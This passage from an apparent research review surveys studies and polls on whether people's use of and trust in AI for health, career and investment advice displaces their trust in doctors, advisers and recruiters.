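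Whether the doctor or the AI diagnoses first also seems to matter to Americans. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most. About 27 percent chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then checks with AI, and only 8 percent chose an AI that diagnoses first and a doctor who reviews the result. But 63 percent preferred a doctor who relies on expertise alone. This does not necessarily conflict with the German finding that some uses of AI do not harm trust, because a forced choice does not show how strong a preference is.

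### Who answers for a mistake

Cambridge Judge Business School describes two experiments from 2026 in which people read about injuries caused by medical care. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when the care involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor.

The second experiment compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the AI did the main task with little oversight. In the second, the AI produced an answer that a doctor then reviewed or built on. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. Participants blamed the hospital least, and were least inclined to complain, under the third arrangement. A doctor who only reviews or builds on the AI's answer thus seems to protect the hospital less from blame and complaints than one who also assesses the case independently.

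These experiments measured reactions to the hospital, so they don't show that active involvement protects trust in the doctor. It might reduce that trust. If the public blames the hospital less because a doctor made the decision, the doctor may get more of the blame. Many doctors seem to expect this. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 percent of doctors said the clinician alone would be responsible if a patient came to harm after AI was used. Another 48 percent said the clinician would share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both, and nobody held the developer solely responsible.

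Some patients take the same view. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interview studies, said that "the AI is not responsible; that's just a tool" and that the doctor must do the checking. Others did not know whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would be responsible for a mistake, and this uncertainty made them distrust AI.

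People may blame doctors less for wrongly rejecting AI advice if the doctors first made their own assessment without it. Schaffernak and colleagues describe a mock malpractice study in which members of the public judged a doctor who had rejected correct AI advice about a CT scan. Participants were harsher when the doctor had read the scan only once, after seeing the advice, than when the doctor had first read it without AI and then read it again.

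### Whether professionals should disclose their use of AI

If mentioning AI lowers trust, professionals have a reason not to mention it. But many doctors think openness builds trust. The doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a study of mental health care, expected patients to trust them to use AI well if the doctors were open about using it. In the Sydney survey, 89 percent of junior doctors thought clinicians should tell patients when they use AI.

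Patients disagree more about whether a doctor's use of AI matters. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't concern anyone else. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The first patient already trusted the doctor, so AI use made little difference, whereas Doctor M was a stranger.

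The experiments compare patients who are told about AI with patients who are not. They don't include patients who are told nothing and find out later, who might feel deceived as well as wary. Without that test, it is hard to say whether patients who aren't told will keep their trust or just lose it later. The German results suggest a safer approach, in which the doctor gives a diagnosis first and then explains that an AI system will check it.

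Doctors could also attract patients by advertising that they avoid AI. Those patients would be giving up better care if AI substantially improves doctors' decisions, but the profile of Doctor M contained no information on how much it does.

### When clients consult AI

Professionals may also think less of clients who use AI. In *Offended by the Algorithm*, Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira report four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 adults. According to Setionago (2026), in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*, only the first experiment recruited people with real experience giving advice. Participants in the other three imagined working as advisers in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition. All of them read about a client who had received their advice and also consulted either an AI or another human adviser.

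One scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, asked participants to imagine working at a travel agency. They had spent an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America, but the client then booked it through another travel agent, either a person or an AI. A few months later, the client came back to book a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time with the client if the other agent had been an AI. They lost the booking in both versions, so the lost business can't explain the difference.

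In the experiments, participants' motivation to work with the client and their willingness to continue the relationship both fell more when the second adviser was an AI. Participants also rated clients who used AI as less competent and less warm. The effect persisted when the client had used AI only for background information or to supplement the human's advice.

Spassova and Palmeira attribute this to advisers feeling offended. Advisers think AI is far inferior to them, so a client who consults both seems to put them on the same level as AI. Spassova doubts that better AI will make the comparison less insulting, because AI also threatens advisers' jobs and their sense of what they contribute.

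Advisers may also resent the extra work. In National Magazine's *When the robot does the research*, a Canadian lawyer describes receiving long, confident-sounding AI-generated memos from a client. Explaining everything in them that did not apply to the client's case would probably have wasted the lawyer's time. A lawyer could resent that work without feeling insulted, and might not mind a client who brought a couple of good questions.

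It is uncertain how far these findings apply to doctors. Most participants were playing a role, and the studies measured intentions, not advisers' actual effort or the quality of their advice. Doctors also have professional duties to patients that travel agents don't have to customers. Spassova expects the effect to be weaker when the client and adviser have worked together for a long time, but the experiments did not test this.

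If professionals do make less effort for clients who use AI, those clients may come to trust them less because they are getting worse service. An observer could mistake this for trust in AI displacing trust in the professional.

### Why clients keep quiet about AI

Spassova advises clients not to tell their advisers that they have consulted AI, especially when the relationship is new. Many patients seem to have reached the same conclusion. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, 519 of whom had used AI before a medical visit. Of those 519, 82 percent said they had not told the doctor and 12 percent said they had. The rest did not remember or said the question did not apply.

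The 428 who said no could give more than one reason. Fear of a negative reaction was cited by 88 percent, and not wanting to undermine the doctor's authority by 73 percent. Only 30 percent said that the doctor had not asked, and 29 percent that they had not thought it important. Most therefore seem to have kept quiet deliberately.

The 82 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many patients hide AI use during appointments. The survey did not confirm that the appointment took place, and 144 of the 519 said they had at some point decided against a visit because AI suggested they did not need one. But the share answering no was almost the same, at 83 percent, among the 284 who said they had never done so. A larger problem is that Wójcik and colleagues recruited mainly through Instagram, so their sample was younger and probably more interested in AI than the Polish population.

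Patients may expect a worse reaction than they would get. In Kirchberger's survey, 58 percent reported that a doctor responded collaboratively when they brought up information from AI, 24 percent reported a neutral response, and only 8 percent a dismissive or defensive one. But all 524 participants answered this question, and it is unlikely that all of them had discussed AI with a doctor, so some were probably imagining the conversation. Those who did have one may have spoken up because they knew their doctor would be receptive.

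Even if patients accurately remember their doctors being polite, that would not contradict Spassova and Palmeira's results. Patients can report only what the doctor said, whereas Spassova and Palmeira asked advisers in their experiments how they privately felt. A professional can say "let's look at this together" and still be less keen to see the client again.

Patients can also use what they learned from AI without naming the source. Half of the 880 Polish respondents who had used AI for health said they had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendation afterwards, far more than the share who told a doctor about using AI before a visit. In China, many patients interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* presented AI's suggestions as their own thoughts. One said, "I was worried he'd think I didn't trust him".

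This can work well when the suggestion is good. Another interviewee, whose gum disease flared up one night, learned from an AI that irrigation might help. The next day the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient, afraid of extraction, asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

Hiding AI use from a doctor is riskier when the AI is wrong, because the doctor can't correct a mistake they don't know about. It also leaves the doctor unsure what the patient has heard, which makes advice harder to give in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. Asking patients may not help if they fear the doctor's reaction, but a doctor who first says that using a chatbot is normal would probably learn more.

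Patients may also withhold information from the AI. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, another 2026 study found that people described the symptoms of a fictional illness less well when they thought they were writing to an AI than to a doctor. A patient who doubts the chatbot and hides her use of it from her doctor could then get worse advice from both.

### When AI supports or explains the doctor's diagnosis

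The Chinese study, which combined 48 interviews with a survey of 546 adults, also gives the most detailed account of how patients' own use of AI might strengthen their trust in doctors. Patients gained confidence when the AI's assessment matched the doctor's. They also used AI to make sense of a diagnosis after a short appointment, and for some this eased the suspicion that the doctor was prescribing too much.

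In the survey, people who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also trusted doctors more. Each additional point in their rating of the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.48 points more trust in doctors. Statistically, agreement between the AI and the doctor accounted for 0.10 of this, and a better understanding of the doctor's reasoning accounted for 0.13. Neither factor accounted for the remaining 0.25.

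If trust in AI simply displaced trust in doctors, people who rated AI highly would trust their doctors less, but the survey found the opposite. These figures don't show that using AI made anyone trust their doctor more, however. All the survey's main measures were positively correlated, which may be because some people are more trusting than others or more inclined to agree with survey statements. The correlation between ratings of AI and trust in doctors was 0.49, close to what Everett and colleagues report for trust in people and trust in automation. The survey researchers did not adjust for other differences between respondents, such as age or chronic illness.

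Trust in a doctor may also make people more likely to report that the AI agreed with her. Respondents judged from memory whether it had. Someone who trusts her doctor may read a vague answer as agreement and forget the parts that didn't fit. She may also tell the chatbot the doctor's diagnosis before asking for its assessment. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually supported what people already planned to do, so its agreement in such a case would be weak evidence that the doctor was right.

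Similarly, a clear explanation can increase trust without showing that the diagnosis is correct. If a patient asks a chatbot why her doctor prescribed a statin, it can give good general reasons for taking one, whether or not she needs it.

Patients also use doctors to test AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients checked chatbots' answers against their doctors' explanations. They trusted the chatbot more when the two matched and less when they conflicted. The theoretical model predicts this for a patient who starts with more confidence in the doctor.

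When an AI and a doctor disagree, resolving the conflict can instead lower the patient's trust in the doctor. One of the Chinese interviewees had radiating pain that an AI suggested might be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. A second doctor then confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the patient came to trust the first doctor less. The patient did not lose trust in doctors in general, and continued to rely on them for confirmation and treatment. The loss of trust in the first doctor can be explained by what the patient had learned about that doctor's judgement, without assuming that trusting AI more means trusting doctors less.

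Such cases were rare in the interviews, but recruitment may have made them rarer. People who volunteer to talk about using AI for their health may have had unusually good experiences with it, and two thirds of the interviewees were aged 25 or under. The survey accepted only people who had both used AI for a health question and seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months. It therefore left out anyone who had stopped going to the doctor after starting to use a chatbot, the group in which displacement would be easiest to find.

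## Field studies of job seekers, patients and investors

Field studies track real decisions about jobs, health or savings as people make them, so they can include people who stop consulting professionals. Irlenbusch warns that results from field experiments may still depend on the population, organisation and task, and on who chooses to use AI. Field studies also mostly record what people do, which leaves open how much of that behaviour comes from trust.

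### Career guidance from a person, an AI or both

The trial closest to the question of substitution is under way in Kenya. It randomly assigns about 4,000 young job seekers, in four equal groups, to a human mentor, an AI tool called Compass, both, or neither (Baier, 2026, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*).

The mentors come from the same coastal communities as the job seekers and offer up to six half-hour meetings. Compass asks job seekers about their skills, including experience from informal work, and their preferences, then recommends jobs and career paths. When a job seeker has both a mentor and Compass, the mentor sees the skills, preferences and recommendations from Compass, but not the conversation. Half the people who get Compass also have a second conversation with it about planning and following through. Comparing them with the other half should show whether advice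 helps by informing people or by getting them to act.

The table shows three ways the trial could turn out. The figures are invented percentages of people in work at the end.

| Guidance | Separate effects | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Human only | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| AI only | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Both | 44 | 40 | 48 |
| Interaction | 0 | −4 | +4 |

The interaction in the last row is the result with both advisers, minus the results with only the human and only the AI, plus the result with neither. In the substitutes column, it is 40 − 38 − 36 + 30 = −4. A mentor adds 8 percentage points for people without Compass but only 4 for people with it, so each adviser makes the other less useful. In the complements column, a mentor adds 12 points for people with Compass.

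A negative interaction could arise even if job seekers trusted their mentors no less, because the mentor and Compass may recommend the same jobs, and hearing a recommendation twice may help little more than hearing it once. The public list of outcomes includes whether people take up advice, but not how much they trust either adviser. The June 2026 version of the plan also included how much participants would pay for different forms of counselling, which would have shown more about demand for the human. The record of changes in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026) shows that the August version no longer lists this outcome.

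The interaction is also exploratory in the August version, whereas in June it was one of the main quantities the trial would estimate. This is probably because it is harder to estimate precisely than the overall effect of a mentor. The overall effect is the average of two comparisons, one among people with Compass and one among people without it. The interaction is the difference between them, so its standard error is twice as large. The trial has a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.084 standard deviations, but an interaction would have to reach 0.167 for the same chance. If employment were the only outcome, the 4-point interactions in the table would be about 0.09 standard deviations, and the trial would probably miss them.

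Baier now judges substitution by cost, using a "budget-equivalence criterion". The full analysis plan isn't public, but the general idea is to compare what the same money would buy. Suppose a mentor costs $40 per person and Compass costs $5. With the effects in the table, $4,000 would provide mentors for 100 people and put 8 more of them in work, or provide Compass for 800 people and put 48 more in work. Compass would be the better use of a limited budget even in the complements column. That would matter to a government deciding how many mentors to hire, but it wouldn't measure whether a job seeker with access to both had turned away from the mentor.

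There are no employment results yet. The guidance ran from 22 June to 18 September 2026, and the researchers will measure the main outcomes after six to nine months. The trial is due to end on 31 July 2027.

### Automated advice for the unemployed

Trials of simpler systems have already tested whether people act on career advice given on a screen, without a counsellor to explain it.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, added suggestions to a job-search website for people in a British employment programme. Most participants had been out of work for over a year, and more than half had a disability. When someone chose an occupation to search for, the site suggested up to ten others that need similar skills or that workers in the chosen occupation often move into. It also listed 18 occupations that require no qualifications.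 The suggestions came from surveys of past job changes and a database of skills, so the site was a much more limited adviser than a chatbot.

Of the 1,394 people in the trial, 800 searched on the site at least once. Among those 800, the suggestions raised the share who found a job lasting at least six months by 3 to 5 percentage points, from 16 percent in the control group after ten months. The gain was about 7 points among people unemployed for more than 18 months, with no apparent gain among the rest. This evidence is fairly weak, because the overall result was significant only at the 10 percent level and was not significant when the researchers included people who had never searched on the site.

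People acted on the suggestions. Those who received them searched for nearly four times as many occupations, although they entered fewer of their own. The increase partly reflects convenience, because the site automatically added any suggestions they selected to their next search. The jobs they found are better evidence. When they found stable work, it was 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be in one of the 18 listed occupations. But this comparison covers only the 151 people who found stable work, and the suggestions may have changed who was among them.

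Everyone in the trial also had access to personal support, and people typically created their accounts in a meeting with a caseworker. In terms of the Kenyan design, the trial compared "both" with "human only". It shows what automated advice adds to human support, but not how well the advice works alone or whether people relied less on their caseworkers after receiving it.

The website and in-person counselling differ much more clearly in cost than in their effect on employment. Belot and colleagues cite an in-person counselling programme in Geneva that raised employment by about 5 percentage points in its first year and had no effect in the second. The programme cost 9,000 Swiss francs per person, at 1,000 a month for six months and 500 a month for the next six. Giving the website's suggestions to one more person costs almost nothing.

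A Swiss trial was less encouraging. *Helping Jobseekers with Recommendations Based on Skill Profiles or Past Experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) reports on 1,264 unemployed people in Zurich, about 14 percent of those invited. One group received recommendations based on their previous job, another received recommendations based mostly on tests of 12 skills and traits, such as memory and tolerance of stress, and a control group received none. Over eight months, neither kind of recommendation had a statistically significant average effect on finding work.

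The skill-based recommendations led people to look at vacancies that suited them better. They also significantly increased job finding among 112 people who had little experience in their previous job and had been poorly matched to it. This result is plausible, because those people had the most to gain from changing occupation. But the researchers compared two kinds of recommendation in four groups, which makes eight comparisons. Even if neither kind had any effect, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result in eight independent comparisons.

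Job seekers had other places to look for work, so the fact that about half of the Zurich participants never clicked on a vacancy doesn't necessarily show distrust. In the British trial, roughly 600 people searched only elsewhere and never found out whether the site would have given them suggestions.

### Job applicants and AI interviewers

A job applicant who chooses to speak to an AI interviewer is choosing an evaluator rather than an adviser. She wants an adviser to be accurate because she will use its advice to make her own decision, but an evaluator helps someone else decide about her, so she may prefer one whose mistakes are likely to help her.

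Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 60 in an interview. One evaluator's scores typically miss an applicant's true ability by 5 points, and another's by 20. If the errors are normally distributed, the chances of getting the job are as follows.

| Applicant's true ability | Precise evaluator | Erratic evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
| 70 | 98% | 69% |

The weaker applicant should choose the erratic evaluator and the stronger applicant should choose the precise one, even if they agree about which is more accurate. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which applicants similarly choose the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. If employers infer ability from that choice, weaker applicants do worse than they would if employers assigned interviewers at random.

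For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines and received about 70,000 applications for real jobs. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI.

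That figure is weaker evidence of trust in AI than it might seem, because human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this. They were choosing only who would interview them. The AI was also more convenient, because it could interview people whenever they liked, including immediately after the invitation. Among remote applicants, 82 percent chose it, compared with 69 percent of those who had come to a recruitment office. The company also had the AI call people who had not responded to the invitation and explain how it worked before asking them to choose.

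Applicants' opinions of AI explain only a little of the pattern. In a follow-up survey, 77 percent of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, but so had 65 percent of those who expected a negative effect. Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, so these percentages may not represent all applicants.

People who chose the AI did slightly worse on later tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. Weaker applicants may have expected to look better to the AI, or they may have found it less embarrassing to make mistakes in front of a machine. Among applicants assigned an interviewer at random, 9.7 percent received a job offer after speaking to the AI and 8.7 percent after speaking to a human, so the AI did not hurt their chances.

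Applicants rated human and AI interviews as about equally fair, though they found the AI less natural to talk to. But 6.0 percent of survey respondents interviewed by a human reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3 percent of those interviewed by the AI. About 5 percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to speak to an AI.

### How applicants see the human alternative

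In the recruitment experiment that Irlenbusch reviews, women may have preferred AI evaluation because they expected bias from people. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) also reports that men applying for the same web developer job completed their applications less often when told that AI, rather than a hiring team, would evaluate them.

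The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. According to the paper, women's completion rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men's, and this closed 36 percent of the gender gap. Taken literally, those figures imply an original gap of more than 80 percentage points, which seems too large.

The women's caution about human evaluators was justified. In a second experiment, technology workers who scored the applications gave women substantially lower scores than men when they could see names, but similar scores when names were hidden. Showing the evaluators the AI's scores also removed the gap. Men may have been less keen on AI evaluation because they expected to lose an advantage. The same announcement could therefore attract women and deter men even if both had the same opinion of the AI, because they expected different treatment from humans.

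This difference between men and women did not reappear in a later experiment with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) invited some applicants to record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. Only 40 percent completed the recording, compared with 68 percent of those invited to a live online interview. In a control group asked only to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did.

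Some applicants learned that AI would evaluate their recorded interviews, and others that the hiring team would. Those in the AI group were 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Men were somewhat more likely than women to complete a recorded interview, but the researchers found no sign that men or women preferred either evaluator.

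The recording seems to have put people off much more than the AI did. The researchers asked 606 people with relevant skills to imagine being invited to either a recorded or a live interview. The recorded-interview group thought the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, compared with 21 percent in the live-interview group. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. People may reasonably put less effort into an application when they think the employer has invited many others and committed none of its own time.

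A similar concern about competition could affect how people respond to job recommendations. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed 4,534 students at an American university about short-term jobs. Some emails attributed the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, some attributed it to the employer, and some gave no source. Both attributions were accurate, because employers had chosen keywords and software had matched them to students' profiles.

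About 8.2 percent of students clicked on the link overall. Attributing the recommendation to AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, while attributing it to the employer made almost no difference. These recommendations are closer to advice than an interview is, because students could follow or ignore them. But a student who thinks an algorithm has sent the same email to hundreds of people may think she is less likely to get the job, even if she trusts the algorithm's assessment that she would be good at it.

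The drop was larger among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 4.8 percentage points. Bana and Boudreau suggest that these students may be more averse to algorithms because they know less about them. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence for aversion.

A low completion rate for AI interviews is poor evidence of aversion to AI without a comparable rate for human interviews. In one experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 job applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Everyone received the same invitation, and many applicants might also have skipped an equally long interview with a person.

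### Patients and the demand for doctors

In medicine, one field experiment links trust in AI directly to demand for a professional. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Do Mildly Ill Patients Really Need an Offline Doctor?*, studied how 676 people with mild illnesses responded to AI diagnosis. They examined how intelligent the AI was, how well it explained its diagnosis, and how far it considered what was unique about the patient.

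The researchers also distinguished between two kinds of trust. Cognition-based trust comes from judging that an adviser is competent and reliable, while affect-based trust comes from an emotional connection, such as feeling that the adviser cares. People who trusted the AI more had less demand for an in-person doctor, and this link was stronger for cognition-based trust. Among people with more medical fear, the link was weaker for cognition-based trust and stronger for affect-based trust.

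This is evidence that AI can substitute for a visit to a doctor, but not that trust in AI displaces trust in doctors. The study also covers only demand for offline care, so some of these patients might still have wanted to speak to a doctor online.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether trust caused the fall in demand, because they can give people a better or worse AI but can't directly assign how much people trust it. A clear explanation from the AI might increase a patient's trust and also answer the question she was going to ask her doctor. Demand would then fall as trust rose, even if trust had no effect on demand.

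In a second study, of 205 critically ill people, Chen and Lu found that participants could also come to trust a well-designed AI, but this trust did not significantly reduce their reliance on in-person care. They conclude that AI diagnosis does not substitute for doctors when patients are critically ill. This is plausible because these patients usually need treatment as well as a diagnosis. But the study had less than a third as many participants as the first, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its estimates would be about 1.8 times as uncertain if responses varied equally in both studies.

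Neither of these studies shows whether access to a chatbot changes how often people see a doctor. They link demand to trust in AI, but don't compare visits by people with and without a chatbot. The chatbot experiment in a Chinese hospital doesn't answer the question either, because its patients already had appointments. People's own reports of skipped visits are also insufficient, because they can't show what the same people would have done without AI.

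Causal evidence would require comparing similar groups with and without access to a chatbot. Researchers could randomly offer a chatbot to some people before they fell ill, then use medical records to count both groups' visits to doctors. They could also look for a natural experiment, such as a health insurer introducing a chatbot in one region a year before another. Visits in the two regions would need to have followed similar trends beforehand, or the researchers might mistake an existing difference for the chatbot's effect. They would also need to count online consultations, since a patient who replaces a clinic visit with a video call is still relying on a doctor.

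Even an accurate count of visits could miss most of the chatbot's effect. Suppose 100 people in a town would normally see a doctor this month. A chatbot persuades 20 of them to stay at home and persuades 15 people who would not otherwise have gone to make an appointment. Visits fall by only 5 percent, although the chatbot changed 35 people's decisions. It was a substitute for the doctor in the first group and a complement in the second. To learn whether patients were better off, researchers would also need to know how ill the people in each group were.

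### Investors and the price of a human adviser

Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend or manage an investment portfolio based on a client's savings, goals and willingness to take risks. Hybrid services add a human adviser.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied clients of an Indian brokerage who could use an automated tool to choose shares. Clients who had owned shares in only a few companies became better diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile. Clients who already owned shares in many companies traded more after adopting the tool, but their average performance did not improve. The brokerage's human advisers helped bring clients to the tool by calling them to promote it.

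Rossi and Utkus studied a large American hybrid service in *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?* (2020). Its clients moved money out of individual shares and actively managed funds and into cheaper index funds, which reduced their risk. These clients had previously managed their own investments, so the study can't show whether people leave human advisers for algorithms. All of them received the hybrid service, so it is also hard to separate the human advisers' effect from the algorithm's.

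In a related survey, *The Needs and Wants in Financial Advice*, Rossi and Utkus found that people often hire human advisers for reasons other than higher returns, such as peace of mind. An adviser who reassures a client during a market crash could also keep her from abandoning the algorithm's plan. The human would then complement the algorithm by making the client rely on it more.

A direct test would give randomly chosen clients of an automated service free access to a human adviser and compare how many in each group kept to the plan. To test for displacement, researchers would start with clients who already had a human adviser, give some of them an algorithm as well, and measure their trust in the human before and after.

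Comparing clients who choose different services is less informative, partly because companies have a reason to offer human advice only to people with larger accounts. Suppose an automated service charges 0.25 percent of a client's savings each year and a hybrid service, which adds a human adviser, charges 0.65 percent. A client with $20,000 would pay $80 a year more for the hybrid service, and a client with $500,000 would pay $2,000 more. If the adviser's time costs the company $150 a year per client, adding the adviser loses the company $70 a year on the first client and earns it $1,850 on the second.

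Clients with a human adviser would then tend to be richer, and they might also be older and more experienced. Differences in how they invest, or in how much they trust professionals, could come from their wealth, age or experience. A client with $20,000 who uses the automated service may trust human advisers completely, but have too little money to qualify for one or think the advice isn't worth another $80 a year.

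## Surveys of whom people trust and consult

Researchers can use polls to ask people whom they trust, whom they consult and why, instead of inferring trust from their choices. National polls also reach people who have stopped seeing a doctor, whom studies of patients often miss. But polls rely on people's own descriptions of their habits and motives, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

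### How large the gap in trust is

In October 2025, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,096 American adults how much they trusted AI for health information compared with their own health care provider. Burke-Garcia (2025), in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, reports that only 6 percent trusted AI more and 15 percent trusted the two equally. At most 79 percent trusted AI less, since some of the remaining respondents may have been unsure.

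A comparison like this doesn't show how much people trust either adviser. Someone who trusts both highly could give the same answer as someone who thinks both are useless. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, instead asked 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 how much they trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Among those who had used AI for physical health in the past year, 69 percent trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with 18 percent of those who had not. Users made up 29 percent of adults, so about a third of all adults trusted AI by this measure.

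West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a much lower figure for trust among users. West Health, which is a group of nonprofit organisations, surveyed 5,660 adults with the polling company Gallup between October and December 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 33 percent trusted the information, 34 percent distrusted it and 33 percent did neither. Only 4 percent strongly trusted its accuracy.

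Much of this difference probably comes from the answer choices. KFF counted "a fair amount" of trust as trust, while Gallup let people take a neutral position, and a third did. If half of them had chosen trust instead, Gallup's figure would have been about 50 percent, still well below KFF's.

The gap between professionals and AI looks smaller when people rate only the sources they use. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* describes a Pew Research Center poll of more than 5,000 adults. Of those who got health information from providers, 95 percent called it at least somewhat accurate, and 76 percent of chatbot users called theirs accurate. But only 22 percent of adults got health information from chatbots. People who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, so the share of all adults who would call them accurate is probably well below 76 percent.

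KFF also asked people who had used AI for physical or mental health why they had done so. Eighteen percent said a major reason was that its information seemed as reliable as a provider's, and 65 percent said this was at least a minor reason. Since 32 percent of adults had used AI this way, that 65 percent is about 21 percent of all adults, the same share that trusted AI at least as much as their provider in NORC's poll. The exact match is partly coincidence, because NORC's figure includes people who had never used AI.

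### Information, diagnosis and the final decision

Americans are much more open to AI assisting with health care than making decisions about it. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they would accept AI alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI for each of eight health care tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 26 percent would let AI translate for a patient on its own, and another 52 percent would accept it with human review. About half or more would accept AI analysing scans or explaining lab results if a human reviewed its work. But only 5 percent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 percent did not want AI used for claims at all.

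A patient can ignore a chatbot's explanation of her blood test, but an insurer's decision binds her. She may be happy to use AI for information without trusting it to make any decisions, so polls about information and decisions can give very different results even among the same people.

Survey questions also differ in who is using the AI. When Pew asked about AI in people's own health care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60 percent were uncomfortable and 30 percent comfortable. This question is closer to the experiments on doctors who use AI than to a question about trust in a chatbot. A patient might like checking her symptoms with a chatbot because a doctor will later judge them independently, but dislike the doctor using the same tool.

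Many people who answer such questions have never knowingly received care that involved AI, so they have to imagine it. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 16 percent of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent were not sure. More people wanted to be told about AI use when the task was medical. Of the half of the sample that Pew asked, 56 percent thought a provider should tell them if AI schedules an appointment, compared with 81 percent if it makes a diagnosis.

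Pasquini adds that 47 percent of adults expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10 percent expect an improvement. These are forecasts, and people could make them without having lost any trust in their own doctor.

### Why use can rise without trust

In May 2026, 29 percent of adults told KFF (2026) that they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17 percent two years earlier. Combining different polls into a trend is riskier because they define use differently. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the highest figure in the table.

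| Reported by | When | What counted as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDRAP (Pew) | October 2025 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | October 2025 | Ever having used AI for health information | 27% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Seeking health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
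| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | Ever using chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

Pew's figure rose 12 points in eight months, but the later poll also prompted respondents with eight specific reasons, which may have reminded some of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

Attitudes have not improved as use has grown. A survey of 1,007 adults by Ohio State University's medical centre found that 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024, according to CIDRAP. In Pew's June survey, 37 percent expected AI in medicine to improve patients' health and 36 percent expected it to make their health worse, similar to the results in 2022.

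People have reasons to use AI that don't require much trust. In West Health and Gallup's survey, 71 percent of recent users wanted answers quickly and 67 percent were curious about what AI would say. A free, moderately reliable answer can be worth reading if the reader checks it before acting. But checking may be difficult. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, only 20 percent of Americans said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

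People also give AI tools their medical data despite misgivings. KFF found that 41 percent of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Of those who had, 65 percent were concerned about its privacy. Older Americans seem more reluctant. In a survey of people aged 50 and over for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 69 percent were not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool, mainly because they trusted an in-person doctor more.

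Growth in AI use can also lower the share of users who trust it by changing who the users are. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 use AI for health, and 15 of them trust it. Suppose 20 of the other 80 trust it too. If 20 of the non-users then start using it, 10 of whom trust it, the share of users who trust it falls from 75% to 62.5% without anyone changing their mind.

| | Users who trust AI | Non-users who trust AI | Everyone who trusts AI |
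|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 of 20 (75%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 35 of 100 |
| After | 25 of 40 (63%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 35 of 100 |

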